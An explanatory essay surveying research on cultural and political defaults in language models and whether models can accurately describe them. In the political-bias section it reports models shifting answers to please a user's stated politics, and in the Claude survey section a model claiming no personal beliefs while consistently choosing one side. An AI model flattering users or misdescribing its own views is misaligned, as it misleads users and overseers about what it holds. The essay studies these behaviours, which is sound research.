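# Can Language Models Recognize and Report the Cultural Defaults They Take for Granted?

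## What a cultural default is and what counts as reporting it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and can use this ability to answer almost any question in writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them for advice on inheritance, marriage, illness and work, and much of that advice has to assume something about what matters in life. These assumptions often belong to particular cultures, mostly Western and English-speaking ones. Researchers have measured this slant from outside for several years. It is a different question whether a model can correctly describe what its own answers assume, and whether training can make it better at doing so.

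In an invented example, a user writes that her mother is 81, lives alone and keeps falling, and asks whether to move her into a care home. She mentions no country, religion or family custom. The model answers that the choice is her mother's as long as her mother's mind is clear, that the user has a right to her own life and need not feel guilty, and that a good home could leave both of them more independent. Many readers in Chicago or Copenhagen would find this sensible and think no more about it. A reader in Seoul might notice that the answer leaves out what a daughter owes her mother and what the user's siblings think.

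### Defaults and WEIRD people

The term "cultural default" comes from cultural psychology. In *Cultural Defaults in the Time of COVID*, Markus, Tsai and colleagues (2024) use it for "commonsense, rational, taken-for-granted ways of thinking, feeling, and acting" that are more common in some places than in others. They compared how officials in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea talked about the pandemic. The American defaults they list include personal choice and self-regulation, which rest on a view of people as choosing their relationships and able to change them. The East Asian defaults include social choice and social regulation, which rest on a view of relationships as lasting and hierarchical. The care-home answer closely fits the first view. Markus and colleagues hold that each set of defaults makes sense where it is common, and they object to describing defaults as biases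 that should be removed.

For a language model, a cultural default is an assumption, value or framing that the model applies when nobody has asked for it and that people in other cultures would not share. If a user writes that her mother has always insisted on running her own life, an answer built on autonomy follows the user's lead, so it isn't a default. Advice to have a doctor look into the mother's falls is unrequested, but few people anywhere would object to it, so it isn't one either. The second condition is harder to apply because people within a culture disagree. Calling something a default is therefore a claim about how common a view is in different places, and it needs data on people as well as on models. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) reviewed 20 papers from that year and found that the literature tends not to define the bias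 or the people it affects. The papers do contain clear examples, such as models suggesting alcohol after prayer and medical models recommending Western treatments while leaving out African traditional ones.

The slant is usually called WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, originally used the term for the people psychologists study. In leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007, 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. Henrich and his colleagues also argued that these subjects are often outliers, so findings about them are a poor guide to everyone else.

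Morality was one of their examples. Western subjects judge right and wrong mainly by justice, individual rights and harm, which the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues called an ethic of autonomy. Two other ethics are common elsewhere: an ethic of community, in which duties follow from a person's role, and an ethic of divinity, which forbids degrading what is holy in a person. Someone following an ethic of community would approach the care-home question by starting from what daughters do for mothers. Writers who now call a model WEIRD mean that its answers resemble those of WEIRD people, which has to be established by survey.

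### Where a default can come from

The most obvious source is the text that a model first learns from. That text was about 93% English for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 90% for Meta's Llama 2, according to figures collected in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the language mix for many later models. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not published it for GPT-4.

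People in Lagos and Delhi also write in English, so the share of training text in English does not show where its writers come from. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore counted how often the American and British forms in 1,813 matching pairs appeared in six public collections of training text. American forms made up 73% to 87% of the cases for spelling and 61% to 75% for vocabulary. These counts are evidence of who wrote the text, but they do not show the writers' opinions on subjects such as care homes. A comparison with British English also cannot show how much of the text came from outside the West.

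Adding languages helps less than one might expect. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) compared collections of captioned images and found that captions in French, German, Spanish and Japanese covered different countries than English ones did, though rich countries were still heavily represented. *Computational Orientalism* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which six models for Indian languages came no closer to Indian values than Western models did. The paper's explanation is that where a model is built matters only if its training text is isolated from Western sources. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of studies and needs more tests.

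The second source is post-training, the training that follows the first pass over text and turns a text predictor into an assistant with a character. In a common form, people choose the better of two answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. If most raters prefer the care-home answer that tells the daughter not to feel guilty, the model learns that attitude, even though no rater wrote a rule about mothers. American forms were again the majority in all 21 public post-training datasets that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, at 80% in data on human and other preferences and 87% in preference data about safety.

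Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, had a language model tag 5.6 million samples for anything cultural, from festivals to social norms. About 65% of their web text had such a tag. The share was 12% in one large set of post-training instructions, 18% in a set of rated answers, and under 1% in a set for teaching step-by-step reasoning, mostly because that set is nearly all mathematics. The drop is so large that its direction is hard to doubt, but the exact figures are less reliable. The web sample contained far more non-English text than most models are trained on, and on English samples the tagger agreed only weakly with human annotators, who agreed only weakly with each other. The ratings in the set of rated answers also came from AI systems. The counts show that post-training offers few opportunities to learn other conventions, but they do not show that raters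 instill particular values.

Developers can also write the values down. Some train their models on a constitution, which is a statement of principles, for instance by having a model judge draft answers against it and then favouring the drafts that fit. A principle such as "respect people's right to make their own decisions", which sounds like ordinary good manners, implies in the care home example that the decision belongs to one person rather than to a family. A constitution matters for self-report because, unlike a set of ratings, it is a text about the model. A model trained on it may therefore be able to recite its principles, whether or not its advice follows them.

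### Four things that people call self-report

Studies use the word "self-report" for several quite different replies. The care-home case keeps them apart.

| Kind of report | What the user asks | What one would check |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | "Do adult children have a duty to look after their parents?" | How people in different countries answer the same question |
| Self-description | "Whose values does your advice about ageing parents resemble?" | The model's actual advice, set against data on people |
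| Prediction of its own behaviour | "If 100 users asked you about a care home, how many replies would mention family duty?" | A count over 100 such replies |
| Unprompted disclosure | Only whether to move her mother | Whether the reply names the assumption it rests on |

A model's survey answer is about the world, so it can reveal a default without describing it, much as an accent can reveal a birthplace the speaker hasn't mentioned. The answer may also fail to reveal the right default, since a model could agree strongly that children have a duty to their parents and still leave duty out of all its advice.

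A model's description of itself is easy to get right if it is vague. Suppose a model describes its advice as leaning Western and individualistic, and measurement confirms this. When asked how many of 100 replies would mention family duty, it predicts 60, but the count is 5. Its general description is right, but it fails to predict the behaviour that the description is supposed to summarize. Another model might correctly predict 5 and still never tell the daughter whose mother keeps falling that its advice starts from individual choice.

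Disclosure is the kind of report that matters most to her, since someone who does not suspect an assumption has no reason to ask about it. A model can easily fake disclosure by ending every answer with a reminder that customs differ between cultures, which is true but does not tell her what the answer assumed. A useful reply would name the particular assumption, for example that it treats the move as her mother's decision where many families would treat it as everyone's.

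### Three ways to be right

Suppose someone asks the model about its advice on parents, and it correctly replies that it tends to favour individual autonomy, a value more typical of Western countries. The model could have arrived at this answer in at least three ways.

A model that says it has a Western slant could be repeating its training text. Plenty of articles say that language models have this slant, and the model only has to change "they" to "I". Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give a good example of what such repetition looks like. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The reply mentioned brainstorming, mental pictures and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not read anything aloud, and the most plausible explanation is that it reproduced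 the way human writers describe their work.

The model could be inferring from its own outputs. In a second case, Comșa and Shanahan asked an older Gemini model whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, was high or low. At a low setting, the model described its recent responses as consistent and focused and correctly concluded that the temperature was probably low. At a high setting, it got the answer wrong. These are single illustrative conversations, so they don't show how often the method works. In the care-home case, the model might find nothing about family duty in its earlier advice and draw its conclusion from that, as anyone with the transcript could.

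Or the model could have privileged access, a way of knowing about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Whatever inside the model tilts the advice towards autonomy would then also shape the description directly, rather than through the words already on the page. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the experimental evidence for such access mixed.

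The boundary between these routes depends partly on how introspection is defined. Comșa and Shanahan count the temperature case as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature setting caused the outputs and the outputs caused the report. The case fails the stricter standard of privileged access, because a bystander could have made the same guess from the same text.

All three routes can produce the same sentence, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used. To tell them apart, one has to find or create cases where they would lead to different answers. For example, a developer could retrain the model on advice from cultures that put family duty first. A model that only repeats what people write about language models would still call itself individualistic, which would now be wrong.

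An easier check is the generic-agent control, which asks the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". Matching answers show no sign of self-knowledge, but they don't prove it is absent, because a typical model should give matching answers. The check is therefore most informative for models that differ from what one would expect of them, such as the models for Indian languages. "An Indian company built me, so my values are Indian" is a reasonable guess, but it would be wrong according to Agarwal's results.

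### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have also found this problem in humans. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the experimenters asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

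Another of their experiments bears more closely on language models. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers rated her and said how much each detail had influenced them. A second group, who never saw the file, heard one-line descriptions of the details and guessed how much influence each would have. On ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the second group's guesses correlated 0.98, so the readers' accuracy need not have come from self-knowledge. On how much they liked the applicant, the readers' reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the second group did about as badly.

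Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups drew on the same common theories about what influences whom. They proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The generic-agent control applies much the same idea to language models.

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion has had critics from the start. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that their review of earlier research was selective, that people may have answered as they thought the experimenter wanted, and that the comparison with observers confounds the test. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objected that the position of a stocking is a cause of the decision, whereas introspection is about the deciding itself. This objection may defend human introspection, but it helps less here, because reporting a cultural default means reporting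 what shaped the answer, and that is the kind of report people got wrong in the shop. Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people could never be accurate.

### Why a default is harder to notice than an opinion

A person or model asked whether divorce is justifiable can see from the question that there are different positions to take. The daughter's question about her mother doesn't show this, because she asks only what to do. The idea that the decision belongs to one individual enters the description of the problem before anyone weighs reasons.

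Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook two kinds of influence in particular, and a cultural default tends to be both. One is context, since a question about an object draws attention away from its surroundings. The other is things that did not happen. The care-home answer is individualistic largely because of what it leaves out, and a reader, or a model rereading its own text, cannot point to an argument about duty that isn't there. The medical advice omits African remedies in the same way.

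The training text probably makes matters worse, because people rarely label the conventions of their own group. An American columnist who writes that parents should decide for themselves does not add that this is an American view. The label appears mostly when outsiders or anthropologists write about the view, so the training text contains the convention far more often than its label. Henrich and colleagues repeat a remark by the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett that other psychologists would bristle if a leading journal of social psychology renamed itself after the American undergraduates who make up most of its study participants.

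Asking directly does not fully solve the problem. In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but when the experimenter apologized and asked about it, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. The experimenter had suggested a plausible cause, and they accepted it. A model that agrees, when asked, that Western culture shaped its advice about the care home may be doing something similar. It might agree just as readily about an answer that culture had not shaped.

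## Surveys put to models: which moral and political defaults they show

A model that describes its advice as Western is right only if its answers are closer to those of Western people than to those of other people. To test this, researchers give models questionnaires that people in many countries have already answered, and compare the results. The model's survey answers are the standard for judging how it later describes itself, so it is important to know how reliable they are.

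### How a questionnaire places a model among countries

Most of this research uses the World Values Survey (WVS), whose interviewers visit people at home in dozens of countries. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) counts 23 WVS questions on ethical norms, 12 on religion, and 49 on trust and organizational membership, among many others. It also notes that the results represent a country's mainstream, not everyone who lives there.

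The best-known summary of these data is a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based on ten of the questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival to self-expression values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the answers that determine where people fall on each axis. People are placed closer to the traditional end if they say God is very important in their lives, abortion is never justifiable, or obedience and faith matter more than independence. They are placed closer to the survival end if they put security before self-expression, are not very happy, are wary of trusting people, would not sign a petition, or think homosexuality is never justifiable. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that independent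 studies have found much the same two dimensions at different times.

Because the questions have different scales, each answer *a* is first converted to a standard score, *z* = (*a* − *m*) / *s*, where *m* is the average answer of all respondents and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely their answers vary. Suppose, with invented figures, that people worldwide average 4 on the ten-point question about homosexuality, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that answers 10 gets (10 − 4) / 3 = 2, and a person who answers 1 gets −1. The position on an axis is the average of the scores for all its questions. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) scores people and models the same way, so any gap between them comes from their answers rather than the scoring. Other researchers use principal component analysis, which gives more weight to questions whose answers tend to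 be correlated.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that the United States lies closer to the survival end of this map than Australia and the Nordic countries do. The map's ten questions also leave out most of what people disagree about, so many studies compare a model with each country over dozens of questions and report a correlation, *r*. It is 1 if the model's answers rise and fall from question to question exactly in step with the country's averages, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. A correlation does not measure how extreme the answers are, so a model can correlate strongly with Germany and still be much more permissive than the average German.

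### The lean in models from 2023 to 2026

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey and sampled 1,000 answers to each question, about as many as a survey of one country would collect. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Great Britain and Germany. They were farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 countries for which a measure of cultural distance from the United States was available, GPT's answers resembled those of a country's people less as that distance increased (*r* = −0.70).

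They also asked GPT 1,100 times to list ways an average person might complete a sentence that starts with "I am". It mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD countries do when they describe themselves, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. A model that treats a Western person as the average person may be unlikely to present a Western assumption as one option among several when it describes itself.

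That version of GPT is long out of date, and results for later models are more mixed. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a 24-question survey based on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They then measured how far each model's scores were from those of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Five models were closest to the United States: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. A Chinese company built the two DeepSeek models, but their scores differed from China's by an average of more than 40 points per dimension. Similarly, the Indian models' answers did not reflect the values of the country where they were built.

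Llama 3.1 and the older GPT-4, however, came closest to Iran. Nothing obvious in their training would explain this, which suggests that such placements can be unreliable. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), a second paper by the same two researchers, used the same survey but asked what "the average person" feels. It again found DeepSeek's models closer to the United States than to China, but DeepSeek-V3's total distance from the United States was about 97 points in one paper and 69 in the other.

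In the widest recent replication, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put the ten map questions to twelve models, from small Chinese ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including the four from China, all landed in the self-expression half. On the traditional-secular axis, they ranged from fairly traditional (−1.72 for GPT-4o-mini) to far more secular than the countries on the map (3.96 for a small Qwen model). Current and recent models therefore seem to share the self-expression values of tolerance and individual autonomy much more than they share a secular outlook.

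### Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 divisive questions

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, studied one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in more depth. He compared its answers to 55 WVS questions with those of 90 countries. The questions cover morality, gender, religion, tolerance, political authority and the economy. He chose questions on which countries disagree most, so the results apply to divisive topics and not to everything a model might advise on.

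Claude answered each question five times in survey form, where it was told to pick the option that best represented its view. Pourdavood also rewrote each question as a request for advice. For example, a question asking for a rating of how justifiable homosexuality is on a ten-point scale became a message from a parent in a traditional family. The parent writes that their 19-year-old son has just come out as gay, that the grandparents call it wrong, and that they are torn. A separate instance of Claude read each piece of advice and rated the position it implied on the survey scale. To check for bias from Claude grading Claude's advice, a human coder also rated 40 of the 715 pieces. The two sets of ratings differed by only 0.175 points on average, though both graders may share the same Western outlook.

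In the survey form, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (*r* = 0.861), followed by those of the Netherlands (0.846) and New Zealand (0.844). The United States ranked 14th (0.769), and Pakistan (0.289) and Libya (0.284) had the lowest correlations. Claude scored 1.881 on the self-expression axis, just above Denmark, the highest-scoring country, at 1.869, but its secular-rational score was about typical for Protestant Europe.

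The result that has drawn the most attention is that Claude's answers fell outside the range of all 90 country averages on 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers.

| Question | Scale | Claude Sonnet 4 | Lowest and highest country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1–10 | 10 | 1.12 and 9.02 |
| Is the death penalty justifiable? | 1–10 | 1 | 1.67 and 7.18 |
| Do men make better leaders? | 1–4 | 4 (disagrees strongly) | 1.73 and 3.69 |
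| Should incomes be more equal? | 1–10 | 2 | 4.37 and 9.37 |

In the first row, Claude answered 10 all five times, while the most permissive country averaged 9.02, so Claude is counted as beyond every human population. But this compares a single respondent with averages, and a country's average can reach the end of a scale only if everyone there picks that end. If 89% of a country's people answered 10 and the other 11% answered 1, the country would average about 9.0, even though most of its people gave exactly Claude's answer. Pourdavood acknowledges that the end of the scale may inflate the effect. "Beyond all humans" is therefore too strong for most of these answers. It would be safer to say that Claude consistently gives one side's answer and shows none of the disagreement that exists even in Denmark. The income question is better evidence that Claude is extreme, because an answer of 2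 is not at the end of the scale and is still more than two points below the lowest country average.

Claude gave the same reply all five times on 40 of the 47 questions, even at the maximum temperature. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same profile (*r* = 0.956).

Pourdavood also tested whether the survey instruction, which told Claude to state its view, had created views that Claude would not otherwise express. He repeated the survey without a system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation starts. Refusals rose from 14.9% to 44.4% of replies, and Claude often said when refusing that it has no personal beliefs. The answers it did give changed much less. On the 33 questions that it answered both with and without the prompt, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98 and differed by 0.21 points on average.

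Claude gave usable answers to 19 more questions only when instructed to choose an option. A model's statement that it has no view on a subject is at least a poor description of its behaviour if it consistently picks the same option when told to choose. The refusals were also uneven. Claude readily disagreed that men make better leaders but often would not answer whether it believed in God, although cultures differ on both subjects.

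The question in Pourdavood's title remains open. He plausibly argues that principles such as choosing the least discriminatory response push answers to the ends of scales. But he had no version of Claude without a constitution for comparison, and models from other developers lean in the same direction. His results also cannot be used to judge the current constitution, because *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), appeared eight months after the version of Claude he tested.

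### When the user names a country

A default matters less if the model drops it after learning something about the user. Pourdavood tested this by putting a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" before each request for advice, for twelve countries from Sweden to Bangladesh. In 75% of the comparisons, the advice received exactly the same score as before. When the score did change, it moved towards the country's actual values 60% of the time, so the information had some effect. But the average shift was 0.108 standard deviations, and the largest for any country was 0.174, for Bangladesh. Researchers usually call anything under 0.2 negligible.

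The style of the advice hardly depended on the country either. Claude described several points of view and leaned towards one of them in 61.4% of all replies, and recommended a course of action in 29.8%. It explicitly left the matter to the user's own culture or values in 3.5%, but never on gender and family, where four in five replies were plain recommendations. A parent in Cairo and a parent in Stockholm would thus get much the same advice about their sons. Pourdavood takes no side on whether this is a fault. Someone who believes that a gay son deserves support everywhere will welcome it, and a user who writes from Egypt may not agree with most Egyptians.

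In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, with 101 WVS questions and thirteen combinations of country and language. They used a scale from 0 to 1 to measure the gap between a model's answer and the answers of people in the country. When the prompt named the user's country, GPT-5.4's gap shrank only from 0.343 to 0.336 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.310 to 0.292. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap shrank somewhat more, and Qwen3-235B's grew slightly.

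They also asked the models to predict how a person from that country would answer. GPT-5.4's gap then fell to 0.270, and Gemini's and Qwen's also fell further than before, though Claude's did not. At least three of the four models therefore have information about other countries' values that they do not use when someone from there asks them a question. This makes it less likely that the defaults come only from a lack of information about the alternatives. These models also have some of the information needed to describe their own slant accurately, since calling an answer Western requires knowing what people elsewhere would say.

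### Political questionnaires

Political tests give a similar picture, though they usually compare models with American positions rather than with countries. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three questionnaires, with 178 statements in all, ten times each. The best known, the Political Compass, has statements such as "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children" and places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. It placed 96.3% of the models in the libertarian-left quadrant.

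The label "libertarian" is misleading here. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the three questionnaires and found that the economic scales agreed closely (*r* above 0.9). But the Compass's social axis barely correlated with another test's scale for attitudes to authority (0.03) and correlated strongly with its scale for cultural progressivism (0.72). A model that called itself libertarian would therefore be repeating the name of an axis, and "economically left and culturally progressive" describes the models better.

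For two models, the researchers could also compare versions before and after post-training. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 moved from near the centre (−0.49) to clearly left (−4.24) on the economic axis, and from −3.12 to 2.81 on the progressivism scale. The 8-billion version moved in the same directions, but much less on economics. Two models from one family are limited evidence, but the results are consistent with the idea that post-training adds some of the slant.

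When 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, they also saw nearly all of the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. They judged one widely used model to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. They were judging answers to realistic prompts, so the peculiarities of multiple-choice tests cannot explain the result. They saw less slant when the models were instructed to be neutral. The same research found that models are poor at predicting whether people would see bias in another model's answer, which suggests they may also be poor at recognizing it in their own.

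Most of this work defines left and right by American politics. Support for public health insurance counts as left-wing in the United States but is an ordinary view in much of Europe, so a left lean on an American scale is not enough to establish a cultural default.

### How much the form of the question matters

All this assumes that a model's answer to a survey question reflects something about the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered and changed only the presentation, such as by reversing the order of the answer options or having the model reply with a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from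 0 to 1.

Earlier work had reported that GPT-4o values human lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking when they asked it to compare countries in pairs on a four-point scale without a neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so the ranking came from having to choose. Many WVS questions also lack a middle option, so some apparent opinions there may also result from forced choice.

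Khan and colleagues also tested how well a few cultural dimensions can represent the rest. They grouped countries by one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions and compared the results with a grouping based on all six. The groupings matched little better than chance, for both people's and models' answers. This is a reason to be cautious about cultural maps with only two axes.

How a model generates its answer can matter just as much. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had small open models explain themselves before answering. The squared distance between the answers of one of them, Mistral, and American averages was 0.188 when it always chose the most probable next word and 0.022 when it chose more randomly. For comparison, the distance is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. The setting therefore determined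 whether Mistral looked like a Western country or was farther from Americans than Iranians are from Germans.

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to put a number on the problem. For each model and question they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between wordings, and divided the sum by how much the models differed from one another:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

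The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Using a friendly or combative tone instead of a neutral one moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between actual countries. On average, both tones moved the models further towards the self-expression and secular end. A high ratio shows that the survey is bad at distinguishing between models, but it reveals much less about whether they share a Western lean. If all models gave nearly the same Western answer, the differences between them, which form the ratio's denominator, would be tiny and the ratio would be large.

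Five identical answers to one wording are not enough to show that a model's view is fixed. In Pourdavood's survey, which repeated the same wording, Claude Sonnet 4 answered the question on homosexuality with a 10 all five times. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the wording and tone, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 points. These results are not directly comparable, because the model versions differ and the second study told the model to answer as a human being. *Clash of Languages* (2026) finds that the language of the question also affects political answers, and that the effect differs by topic.

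### How much the person asking matters

Survey researchers have known for decades that people give different answers to different interviewers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked whether models do the same. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from two political tests, including the Political Compass, and from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, which supplied 1,540 of them. Because they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered the Pew questions, they could work out which group a model was closer to.

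All six models leaned left on all three tests when they had no information about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 Pew questions that divide the parties most and added one sentence before each: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another version, the user identified as a progressive Democrat. For the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

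| What the prompt says about the user | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats (range of six models) | Replies that the user wants the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

With a conservative user, the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to 0.47. Five of the six models crossed the midpoint, while GPT-4o stayed on the left, at −0.50. Measured as a change in distance from each party's answers, the shift to the right with the conservative user was about eight times as large as the shift to the left with the progressive user (0.081 against 0.010).

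Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume a user is left-leaning unless told otherwise. When asked to describe the person behind the question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of 353 descriptions, mostly because of the multiple-choice format. If so, the left lean in political tests comes partly from the models adjusting their answers to suit an academic they assume is asking.

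The large shift is hard to dispute, and it held in repeat tests with more samples and with the randomness turned off. Part of it probably occurs because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could pass for an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. But the shift also appeared, in weaker form, when the user only claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and nobody would take that claim as a request to play a role.

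The evidence that the models answer as they do because they imagine a professor is asking is weaker. They rated the unknown user's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle. When the user claimed to be an ordinary American or a retiree with a survey that had come in the mail, the answers moved right by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 on the same questions when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Claiming to be a student with civics homework made practically no difference. If the models leaned left mainly because they assumed an academic was asking, the lean should have shrunk much more for the retiree. The eight-to-one figure also needs some care, because models that already agree with Democrats on three quarters of the questions have little room to move further left.

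Törnberg and Schimmel add that the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest to the right (*r* = 0.80), and they see this as a sign of accommodation. But there are only six models, and each model's shift is calculated from its starting position. A model that starts further left has further to move to reach the same place, so some correlation of this kind would appear anyway.

### Which of these results a self-description can be held to

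The evidence of stable answers and the evidence of unstable ones conflict less than they seem to. When Sakhawat and colleagues tried ten wordings of the instructions, differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores, and differences in wording for under 2%. This shows that one model stays to the left of another under such changes. But none of the wordings was meant to tell the model who was asking, so all of the models could still move to the right when answering a conservative.

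Törnberg and Schimmel's results are harder to reconcile with Pourdavood's, since a sentence about the user's politics changed the answers a great deal and a sentence about the user's country changed almost nothing. A party label may reveal opinions in a way that a country does not. Models may also adapt more readily when they answer multiple-choice questions than when they write advice to a worried parent, or Claude may adapt less than other models. A difference between models can only be part of the answer, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did shift for the conservative user, though about half as far as GPT-5. Neither study tested the other's sentence on its own questions, an easy experiment that would settle much of this.

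Most models lean towards self-expression values and, by American standards, to the left. This has held so far across every change of method: on different surveys, in advice, in readers' judgments and with users who reveal nothing about their politics. The models' exact positions, however, vary with the method. Claude Sonnet 4 would be right to say that its answers on divisive questions resemble those of Germans more than those of Libyans, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations (0.77 to 0.92 and 0.01 to 0.52) are far apart. It would have no grounds for saying that its answers resemble those of Germans more than those of the Dutch, because the Dutch interval (0.75 to 0.91) almost coincides with the German one.

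An accurate self-description would also have to include the conditions under which a default appears. GPT-5 leans left when it knows nothing about the user, but not when the user has said they are conservative. "I lean left unless you tell me that you are conservative" would therefore be more accurate than "I lean left", but a model would find it much harder to pick up from articles about political bias in AI. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so checking a later model's self-description will require new measurements of that model.

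## Asking models directly about their own slant, and how training shapes the reply

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows its own slant is to ask it and then compare its reply with the slant measured in its other answers. Searches of the literature up to November 2026 found no study that does both for political or cultural slant. Some studies come close, and a few could be mistaken for having done both.

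### Self-placement in name only

In *Researchers* (2026), a University of Copenhagen news item, Stephanie Brandl says that all the chatbots her team tested "place themselves at the centre or to the left of centre". However, the chatbots only filled in a candidate test from the 2022 Danish general election, and the researchers used the answers to place them close to parties such as the Social Democrats. A model could give the same answers and still describe itself as a conservative.

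*Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Wan, 2025) has a "self-awareness" condition, but this only involved telling the models that other participants would see their answers and might rely on them. The 28 models still rated 640 statements about the world, on authority, equality, autonomy and fate. Most favoured equality and individualism and rejected fatalism, and mentioning an audience changed their ratings little. Törnberg and Schimmel got much larger shifts by naming the user's party, so perhaps an audience affects a model's answers mainly when the model can infer what that audience thinks.

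*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) comes closer because it uses a self-placement question. A model played 791 personas, or fictional people, who placed themselves on a scale from 1 (furthest left in Spanish politics) to 10 (furthest right). In one set of personas, 41% answered exactly 5. In a second set, with a different kind of profile, only 17% did, compared with 22% of real respondents in a Spanish poll. The replies belong to the characters, so they don't show what the model would answer for itself. But they do reveal a problem with the scale, which has its midpoint at 5.5. A model that picks 5 to look neutral has, read literally, placed itself slightly to the left.

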